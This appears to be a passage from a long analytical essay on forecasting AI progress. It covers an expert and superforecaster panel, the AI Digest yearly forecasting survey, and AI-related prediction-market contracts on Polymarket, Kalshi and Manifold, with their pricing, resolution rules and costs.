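| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Some participants changed their views much more than these small averages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% had raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% had lowered it by more than one. About a quarter of the panel had therefore substantially changed its view of AI's long-term importance, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

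The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts. The level they most often rated likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026, the same as the experts' level that year, and the two groups' probabilities were almost identical. On the eight-hour time horizon, the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, they had been more cautious about AI than the experts, and less accurate. For this panel, it would no longer make sense to trust experts over superforecasters on the grounds that superforecasters are too slow.

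### When the panel expects general AI

The eighth wave also included a question about general AI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour for the same work. (A footnote in the institute's own summary describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is stricter.)

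The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system existed. If this happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

The institute summarised this as a median forecast that general AI "will occur by 2050", but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen before 2100. Someone who held all of the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is in about 2057 if probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065.

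Two months later, the median on Metaculus's question about general AI was November 2030. The Metaculus criteria require a robot that can assemble a model car, while the panel's leave out physical work, so the panel's question is easier in that respect. But if AI fell short in even one occupation, that would delay its resolution. The panel's question also requires most panellists to agree that the standard has been met, and people may take years to accept that.

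### Questions settled by panellists' opinions

The organisers resolve questions with outside data where they can. When no data exist, they plan to ask panellists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. They may also reward panellists for how their answers compare with those of others, as in reciprocal scoring, though Murphy and colleagues did not use this in the first three waves.

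Other questions were written to be about the panellists' future opinions. In the first wave, for example, people described the main weaknesses of AI in their own words. The organisers turned the most common answers, such as made-up facts and shallow reasoning, into a list for the second wave. Panellists then forecast what share of the experts would consider each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

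This avoids the problem that Metaculus had with the Loebner Prize, because no contest or benchmark has to last until 2030. But the panel has to last, and its membership will change. Suppose 100 panellists vote on whether general AI exists and 45 say yes, so the question stays open. If 20 of those who said no then leave, the share saying yes rises to 56% and the question resolves Yes, even though nobody has changed their mind and AI has not improved.

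Forecasters also have to predict their colleagues' judgments. An expert who expects general AI in 2040, but thinks most panellists will need another five years to accept that it has arrived, should answer 2045. A reader who takes 2045 as the expert's own date for general AI will be wrong by five years.

### The error in the first report

A question of this kind led to a mistake in the panel's first report. The organisers had described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms every human programmer and reduces years of research to days or weeks. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

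The average forecast was that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The report presented these figures as the chances of each scenario happening. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) compared this to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. Someone who forecasts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

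Another critic, who writes under the name titotal, analysed the error in more detail and helped persuade the institute to correct it. Titotal separated three questions that the report had confused:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

A single set of beliefs can give three different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer to the second question is then 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). If she expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" when it is true and 20% when it is not, she expects an average share of 35%.

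Even that third answer depends on the scoring rule. The organisers score single-number forecasts by squared error, and the average, 35%, minimises the squared error she expects. If they used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks more likely of the two.

A forecast of opinion sometimes equals a probability. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree, so the share will be near 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 30% chance will minimise the expected squared error by answering 30%. The institute's original reading would have been fair if the panellists of 2030 were sure to be unanimous and right. But one of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while others considered that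 scenario highly ambitious for 2030. Such disagreement about what AI can do today makes unanimity in 2030 unlikely.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not fix the data, because nobody knows how many panellists had understood the question. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly about the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering with a probability instead. The organisers had already dropped a question about AI in schools because people had interpreted it in opposite ways.

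The correction doesn't address Bouchard's original objection. The slow scenario already includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and the panel had no option for less progress than that. The label "slow" may have led people to expect more. The report's author answered that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that other questions covered a wider range. Researchers could settle this by giving a random half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI hardly improves and comparing the two halves' answers.

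The institute's researchers have since asked the simpler question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others for their own probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress combined, leaving 38.6% for slow progress. These answers are much easier to interpret but harder to score, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Titotal proposed asking both questions, so that one answer shows what experts believe and the other can earn them a reward.

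Short summaries can mislead even when the question is clear. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that this happened with the institute's blog post on the fifth wave, which included a question about AI forecasters.

### Pay, dropout and delay

The experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete, whether or not their forecasts are accurate. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, which works out to about $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much for each survey and spend a median of 90 minutes, or about $56 an hour. The timer stops when people leave the survey page, so the true hourly rates are lower. Superforecasters work longer for less money, which suggests that the payment isn't what makes people careful.

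The organisers award prizes for accuracy, but forecasters must wait many years for those on the longest questions. The organisers also reward the best written explanations in each survey. Forecasters receive these prizes sooner, but can win them with a persuasive argument for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

The panel has kept its members better than the tournament, which lost half of its experts in a few months. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys, 277 completed the second. Murphy and colleagues report that participation fell by 23% after the first survey, although by these counts it was no more than 18%, and by only 4% after the second. The first and eighth surveys were both completed by 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of those who took part in the first three. Some of the others may have missed only one survey.

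Experts who stay on the panel may differ from those who leave. A breakthrough in AI can make an expert's work urgent, leaving less time for surveys just when that expert's opinion would be most useful. The organisers could check for a difference by comparing the two groups' early forecasts.

Delay in updating forecasts is harder to avoid. The panel meets monthly, but each survey covers new subjects, and the organisers intend to repeat their recurring questions only once a year. In the eight months after they took 19% as the starting point for their FrontierMath question, the record more than doubled. Traders in prediction markets can react to a new model within minutes.

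## The yearly AI Digest survey

A simpler way to collect forecasts is to publish a short list of questions once a year and let anyone answer. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, does this with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the first round, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents could skip any of its 11 questions about the end of 2025.

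Participants answered numerical questions with a middle estimate and, optionally, a range with an 80% chance of containing the answer. The aggregate is the median of the middle estimates. A public leaderboard ranks 413 of the 421 participants by accuracy, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The organisers recruited people through X, a newsletter and their own networks, so most participants already followed AI closely. Epoch AI found that 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. The survey defined general AI as machines that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and half of the participants expected it by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad.

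### The 2025 questions and answers

Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, and four asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The other two covered revenue and public concern. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
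| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
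| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Not resolved |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was too low by an average of about 7 points. That is far better than the early forecasts for MATH, but the average includes a 20-point miss on Cybench.

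Epoch AI suggests that some people ignored the trend on Cybench, while others expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The survey also gave people an outdated record of 35% as a starting point. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding those ten points to the median forecast would halve its error.

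Starting from too high a score may have raised some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Some participants reasoned from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, a model it announced about three weeks into the survey. The organisers did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem, and the rules allowed one. Under those rules, the record at the end of December was 62%.

The OSWorld forecast is harder to judge because the benchmark's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, after forecasters had predicted a score of 60%. An AI scored 72.6% on the revised version.

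#### When the company changes its ratings

OpenAI replaced its risk rating system in April 2025. It had already raised its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy to medium, so those two questions could resolve Yes. The new system left out persuasion.

It also tracked biological and chemical risks differently, and in May the organisers expected to resolve the question about them as ambiguous, but they eventually resolved it Yes. According to Epoch AI, many participants had doubted that a model could help experts invent a new kind of threat, but a model could also be rated high under the old system if it gave enough help to someone with only basic training.

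That one decision greatly affects the crowd's record. The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the biological and chemical question, the average is 0.14. Three questions are too few to measure skill, and all three were about one company's judgment of its own products.

#### Revenue and public concern

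Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at the end of that year closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year instead of 3.4 times.

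Participants' 80% ranges were also least reliable on revenue, where only 58% contained the outcome, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks. The benchmark figures average 81%, but this is limited evidence of good calibration because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so the average rests on only five results.

The survey measured public concern using Gallup's monthly poll on the most important problem facing the United States. The share of respondents naming computers or advancing technology rose by about half, while the median survey participant had expected it to more than quadruple. Some of the participants with the highest forecasts thought job losses and worries about AI safety would quickly make AI a major public issue. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much others think about it, though one question isn't enough to establish that.

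### Before and after o3

The median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. The median was about 10% before OpenAI announced o3 and about 50% afterwards. About a third of the participants answered before the announcement and two-thirds after it, which put the final median near 40%. A survey that closed before the announcement would have missed by 30 points, almost as much as Hypermind's first forecast for MATH.

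The early group could not have known that a model would reach 24% within weeks, exceeding the group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The late group forecast slightly too high. One reason may be that the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the question resolved on figures from Epoch AI, whose best measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

Late entrants also had an advantage on the leaderboard. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its staff, came 41st overall and 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3, so the other 33 people in the top 41 were among the 275 who answered later. The top 41 therefore included 12% of the late entrants and 6% of the early ones, which means a combined ranking partly rewards waiting. Organisers could avoid this by ranking the groups separately or by asking everyone to forecast again on the closing date.

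Another weakness is that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and made the final decisions on how questions resolved, while several of his colleagues competed. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason.

### Do accurate benchmark forecasts support an early date for general AI?

People who expected general AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were about as accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the other group. Higher scores are better, and scores on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time.

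Even a clear gap between the groups would have been weak evidence, because both were scored on the same five outcomes. In a different year, everyone who made high forecasts could have scored better or worse. In 2025, high forecasts did well on Cybench and badly on SWE-bench Verified.

The two groups may also disagree about something that benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date for general AI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores indicate about progress towards general AI. Two people like them could give identical forecasts for next year's scores, and the results would not favour either view.

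The crowd, whose median date for general AI was 2030, was about right on benchmarks, but so were the people who expected general AI later. The benchmark results therefore support the later dates as well as they support 2030, and the AI Futures Project notes that it would be naive to conclude from them that AI is on track for 2030.

### One forecaster's record

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third even though she answered on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. They were also somewhat too high on public concern and far too low on revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion.

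At first she thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for the whole year's total, which turned out to be close to $17 billion. Then she concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected. Her misreading had probably not changed her answer, and the near match with the annual total was a coincidence.

For 2026 she published numerical forecasts and ten concrete tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, such as planning a child's birthday party, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, such as planning a wedding for 100 guests. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten.

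In August she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it had probably produced a simple visual novel. It was still far from achieving the wedding task. She judged that AI had achieved a fourth task, a publishable mathematics paper, "in spirit", because it had proved new results even if it might not explain them well enough for a journal.

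Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The task count is less conclusive. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so at a steady pace three of the five expected tasks would have been done. The count was four, about a third faster than that pace, but without the mathematics paper it was three, exactly on pace.

### The 2026 round

The second survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions resolve on conditions at the end of December, so nobody can score them yet, but several of the quantities have already approached or passed Cotra's forecasts:

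| | Start of 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | About 12 hours (February) |
| FrontierMath, easier three tiers | 40.7% | About 80% | 94% (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion (July, without xAI) |

The September and July figures come from Todd. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath in June may account for some of the rise in that score. Even people who expected rapid AI progress underestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

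The time horizon is uncertain because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The 95% range for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra nevertheless concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast of 24 hours was much too low. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

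The survey asks for the time horizon's doubling time, which makes the answer less dependent on one noisy measurement. The organisers take the models that set records over a twelve-month period, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons, and calculate

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

Manifold opened markets with matching rules, which show what another crowd expected. In March 2026, prices in its market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months. At that pace, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow to about 40 hours in a year. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months.

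The traders and Cotra agreed more closely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The record was 154 when Cotra forecast 169. Prices in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median of about 172.

The new round also measures public opinion with a YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the previous poll, people who saw more drawbacks outnumbered those who saw more benefits by 11 percentage points, and Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* implies that traders expected a gap of about 14. Cotra used a different poll, in which optimists led by about 4 points, so a forecast of "public opinion on AI" is hard to interpret unless it names the poll.

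### Why the crowd did better on benchmarks in 2025

A shorter lead time can't fully explain why this crowd avoided the large underestimates of earlier contests. In 2021, Hypermind's participants forecast only nine months ahead and still underestimated the MATH score by 38 points. The AI Digest survey can't show how much lead time mattered, because all its forecasts were for about a year ahead.

There is better evidence that the choice of participants mattered. In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did. The AI Digest crowd had forecast 40% by the end of 2025, although it answered more than six months earlier. The panel's background data gave a lower starting score, 19% instead of 24%, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

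Following AI closely can also make people expect too much. Epoch AI's reviewer wrote in May 2025 that the FrontierMath record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, but it reached only 40.7%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The survey had no comparison group of people who paid little attention to AI, so it can't show how much their absence improved the median.

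The effect of new information is much easier to see. The o3 announcement moved the FrontierMath median by about 40 points, and people who forecast before it underestimated progress just as earlier crowds had. These early forecasters may have differed from later ones in other ways, since the organisers didn't assign people to answer early or late, but such a large shift is hard to explain without the news. OpenAI hadn't announced o3 scores on Cybench or OSWorld, and the crowd's forecasts for both were too low.

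The crowd's good result in 2025 could well have been luck. Five related benchmarks in one year provide little evidence of lasting skill, and the FrontierMath median depended on how many people answered after the o3 announcement. The 2026 round tests the same kind of crowd again. If its medians are far too low, as several of Cotra's forecasts already seem to be, the 2025 result will look more like the effect of o3's timing than of skill.

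## AI contracts on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold

The AI Digest survey reflected the o3 announcement only because OpenAI made it while the survey was open. Exchange prices can reflect news at any time, since traders can move them on any day. But most AI contracts on the large exchanges are about which company will lead a ranking in a few weeks or months, and very few are about what AI will be able to do in several years.

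### What people can bet on

*美國預測市場雙雄 Kalshi、Polymarket 爭霸* (方, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket together handle about 97% of trading in event contracts. As of June 2026, Kalshi had processed about $33 billion in trades and Polymarket about $14.5 billion. AI accounts for very little of this trading. Asterisk found a few dozen AI markets in data up to March 2026, and about $25 million in trades on which lab would have the top model on a given date.

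In mid-October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released new models. These prices are a weaker guide to the strength of each company's technology than 吳 takes them to be, because many "best model" contracts resolve on Arena, where people compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. The model that voters prefer may not be the one that solves the hardest problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, had held the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index a month earlier.

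Traders can also bet on release dates. In August 2026, they gave OpenAI a 59% chance of releasing GPT-6 by 15 September and a 72% chance by the end of that month, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (*OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？*, 2026). In July, they had put the chance of a release by the end of September at about 78%. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Release-date prices depend on the engineering, the safety tests and the company's decision about both, so the six-point fall is weak evidence about AI progress.

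The volumes below come from Polymarket and from Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading data. Struct tracks the coding contract for the end of 2025, the one for March 2026, and the last contract, on the page *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score by December 31*.

| Polymarket contract | Deadline | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model | 30 June 2026 | $2.03 million |
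| OpenAI has the best coding model | 31 December 2025 | $852,000 |
| OpenAI has the best coding model | 31 March 2026 | $312,000 |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public | 31 December 2027 | $319,000 |
| Any AI reaches a score of 1560 on Arena's coding ranking | 31 December 2026 | $1,151 |

The last contract is the only one in the table about a level of capability, and 29 people had traded it by June. The contract on OpenAI's coding model at the end of 2025 attracted 1,654 traders and about 740 times as much money. Both are settled using a public leaderboard, so difficulty in checking the answer can't explain the difference. People may find it more fun to bet on a race between famous companies than on a level of capability.

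The amount traded is also a poor guide to how informative a price is. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score by December 31* lists contracts on which of five companies would have the best model at the end of April 2026, with about $686,000 traded in total. Nearly half of that was in contracts on DeepSeek, Baidu and Google, which were all trading at about 0 cents. Some of that trading may have happened while Google still had a chance, but people were also trading contracts that almost everyone expected to be worthless.

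Questions about AI in the 2030s and beyond are easier to find on Manifold than on Kalshi or Polymarket, which decide themselves what to list. Any Manifold user can write a question, and people trade there with play money.

### A contract on a coding ranking

Kalshi's contract on the best coding model at the end of 2026, *CODINGMODEL*, has unusually short and precise terms. A Yes share in a company pays $1 if that company has the top-ranked model on LiveBench's "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. New York time on 31 December. The Coding Average combines scores for generating code and for completing it. LiveBench's makers regularly rewrite the benchmark's questions so that models can't memorise the answers.

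A company could therefore have the best coding model and still lose if LiveBench hasn't posted the model's score by ten that morning. But the terms don't require the winning model to be on sale, which could matter for Anthropic. US export controls forced it to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after announcing it. It brought the model back on 1 July.

商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led the ranking of AI coding models in late August with 85.99 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. OpenAI had four of the top six models. Kalshi traders were bidding almost 60 cents for a Yes share in Anthropic, but a panel of eight gave Anthropic only a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%.

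#### People or AI models?

The panellists were probably people, since 商傳媒 describes the group as experts from different fields who assess and forecast AI questions. But it doesn't name them, and the median of 36.7% leaves a little room for doubt. The median of eight whole percentages is the average of the two middle answers, so it must end in .0 or .5. Either somebody answered in fractions of a percent or the organisers rescaled the answers.

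Seven of the eight also named the lack of a Codex-branded model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series as the factor most likely to change the race. Runs of similar language models could easily agree like this, as could people who had read the same briefing. In either case, eight forecasters who rely on one argument provide much less evidence than eight who reached their views independently.

A No share on Anthropic cost about 40 cents but was worth 65 cents by the panel's estimate, so buying one offered anyone who trusted the panel an expected gain of more than 60% in four months. Forgone interest on savings can't explain why such a large gap persisted. Traders may have seen the panel's argument and rejected it, or few of them may have known about it.

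The outcome will also be only weak evidence about whether the market or the panel forecasts better. The market gives Anthropic a 60% chance of winning and the panel gives it 35%. The forecast that proves closer will have given the result about 1.7 times the other's probability if Anthropic wins, and about 1.6 times if it loses (65% against 40%). A reader who trusted both equally beforehand should favour one only slightly afterwards.

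#### When an unlisted company wins

In August, Kalshi listed contracts on nine companies. If any other company tops the ranking, all nine contracts pay nothing. The panel put the chance of this at 9.5%. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was fifth with 82.47 points. Its model was a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 itself scored 81.45.

Ignoring fees and interest, the nine Yes prices should therefore add up to $1 minus the chance that an unlisted company wins. Using the panel's figure for that chance, the total should be about 90 cents. But Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, a listing for the same contract, shows Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%, a total of 99% for just three companies.

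At those prices, a trader could buy one No share in each of the three for $2.01. If one of them wins, the other two No shares pay $1 each and the trader loses a cent. If any other company wins, all three pay and the trader gains 99 cents. With a 9.5% chance of that, the expected profit is about 8.5 cents, or 4% of the money staked.

In practice, the trader might not be able to buy at the displayed prices. In Robinhood's *Which AI company will have the best coding model on Jan 1*, the Yes prices of the same three companies added up to $1.04. They can't all have been probabilities, since at most one company can win outright. Buyers usually pay slightly more than the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, so the listed companies' prices can easily add up to $1 or more even when an unlisted company has a 5% or 10% chance of winning.

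#### Two contracts that look alike

Polymarket's coding contracts for December 2025 and March 2026 used the same LiveBench column as Kalshi's but different rules. Polymarket checked the ranking at noon, two hours later than Kalshi does, so a model that LiveBench posted at 11 a.m. would count on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Polymarket broke ties in alphabetical order, while Kalshi splits the dollar among the tied companies. In a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI, each Anthropic contract would pay $1 on Polymarket and 50 cents on Kalshi.

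The differences are larger for the end of 2026. Prediction Hunt, a site that compares prices across exchanges, pairs Kalshi's LiveBench contract with a Polymarket contract on which company will be the first to reach a score of 1550 on Arena. It lists Anthropic's average chance across the two as 37.8%, but the contracts are about different events, so the average is not the probability of either one.

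A trader could lose money by treating contracts with different resolution rules as the same. 方 describes how traders look for the same contract at different prices on two exchanges, buy Yes where it is cheap and No on the other exchange, and make a certain profit if the two together cost less than $1. Suppose someone buys Yes on Anthropic on Polymarket for 30 cents and No on Anthropic on Kalshi for 40 cents, expecting a sure gain of 30 cents. If OpenAI reaches 1550 on Arena first, the Polymarket share pays nothing, and if Anthropic also tops LiveBench on 31 December, the Kalshi share pays nothing either, so the trader loses 70 cents.

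### Who decides the outcome

Kalshi resolves its own contracts. Its terms for the LiveBench contract let it review an outcome "at its sole discretion" before paying, and determine the payouts under its rulebook if LiveBench provides no usable ranking. Traders have to trust the company, which is regulated by a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

Polymarket uses an outside system, UMA's Optimistic Oracle, to decide how contracts resolve. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless someone else challenges it in time. If the dispute continues, people who own UMA's token vote on the answer. This avoids giving one company the final say, but the voters may own shares in the contract they are judging.

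On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, although moderators can intervene. This works well for a question about a published score but less well for the "weak AGI" question. Traders couldn't agree on what "weak AGI" meant, so they were betting partly on how the question's creator would interpret it.

Even a contract about a number can be disputed. Polymarket's FrontierMath contract doesn't specify a version of the benchmark, and AI has since passed 90% on the corrected version. Holders of No shares can argue that the contract refers to the original, while holders of Yes shares can reply that the rules don't exclude the corrected version. Both readings are reasonable, and better data about AI wouldn't settle which one applies.

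The LiveBench contract leaves much less room for dispute because it settles on one column of one website at one minute. However, it can pay out on a mistake, because Kalshi ignores revisions that LiveBench makes after the deadline. If LiveBench posts a wrong score at 9:55 and corrects it at 10:05, the wrong company's backers can get paid. A precise rule like this is usually still better for forecasting AI, because such errors should be rare, while a vague term affects how every trader prices the contract from the first day.

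### What it costs to move a price

With the automated market maker that the Good Judgment Project tested, anyone can calculate how thin a market is. Robin Hanson's formula uses a number, b, that controls how far each purchase moves the price. Suppose shares pay $1, the price starts at 50%, and traders buy Y Yes shares and no No shares. In total they pay

b × ln(e^(Y/b) + 1) − b × ln 2

At that point, the price p satisfies 1 − p = 1 / (e^(Y/b) + 1). Putting this into the first expression gives a total of −b × ln(1 − p) − b × ln 2. The cost of raising the price from p0 to p1 is the difference between two such totals:

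cost = b × ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1))

Raising the price from 50% to 60% costs b × ln(0.5 / 0.4), or 0.223 × b. The table shows this cost for a small market and a larger one.

| | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising the price from 50% to 60% | $22 | $223 |
| Expected profit if the true chance is 60% | $2 | $20 |
| Expected loss if the true chance is 50% | $2 | $20 |
| The most the sponsor can lose | $69 | $693 |

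The sponsor, who funds the market maker, can lose at most b × ln 2. The loss approaches this maximum if traders push the price almost all the way to the correct answer. Through this loss, the sponsor pays for the traders' information.

In the small market, a trader can move the price from 50% to 60% with $22, and a headline could then report a 60% chance. The trader gets shares in return, so if the true chance is 50%, the expected loss is only about $2. An AI company that wanted to look like the favourite could easily afford that. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back down, but their expected profit is also only about $2, which may not be worth their time.

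A larger b makes the price harder to distort and pays accurate traders more, but even $20 is very little for an expert's time. The Forecasting Research Institute pays its panellists about $167 for a survey that takes the median expert 44 minutes. A trader who knows that the chance is 60% when the market price is 50% would expect to earn $167 if b were about 8,300. The sponsor could then lose up to $5,750 on one question.

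#### Buying and selling at different prices

In a market where traders deal with each other, thin trading shows up as a gap between the buying and selling prices. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has eight outcomes: seven valuation ranges and no public offering by the end of 2027. After Anthropic reported its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the favourite was $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. A Yes share in that range cost 68.3 cents and a No share cost 37.3 cents, a total of 105.6 cents for a pair that pays $1.

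Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the gap between the buying and selling prices of Yes was 5.6 cents. The same web page showed the chance of this outcome as 65.5% (the midpoint between the two prices), 68% (the buying price) and 62.8% (close to the selling price), so a journalist could quote any of the three.

Buying a Yes share in all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14, although exactly one of them will pay $1. The midpoints between the buying and selling prices add up to about $1.01, so they are much better estimates of probability than the buying prices, particularly for unlikely outcomes. A share in the range from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion cost 11.1 cents to buy, but traders could sell one for only 3.2 cents. The midpoint is 7%, but the true chance might be 4% or 10% and traders would still have no reason to buy or sell at those prices.

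### Bets that take ten years

Long-dated contracts can also stay mispriced however many people trade them, because correcting the price ties up money for years. Suppose the Yes price on an AI milestone ten years away is 15 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 10%. A No share costs 85 cents and, by the trader's estimate, will pay 90 cents on average when the contract resolves. That is a gain of 5.9% over ten years, or less than 0.6% a year. If savings earn 4% a year, the trader can expect to make more by leaving the money there.

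This trader, who is confident that the chance is 10%, has no reason to buy either side of a ten-year contract when Yes costs between about 7 and 39 cents. At 4% interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 67.6 cents today. No has an expected payout of 90 cents, which is worth 60.8 cents today, so the trader will buy it only if Yes costs more than about 39 cents. Yes has an expected payout of 10 cents, which is worth just under 7 cents today, so the trader will buy it only for less than that. Between those prices, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank.

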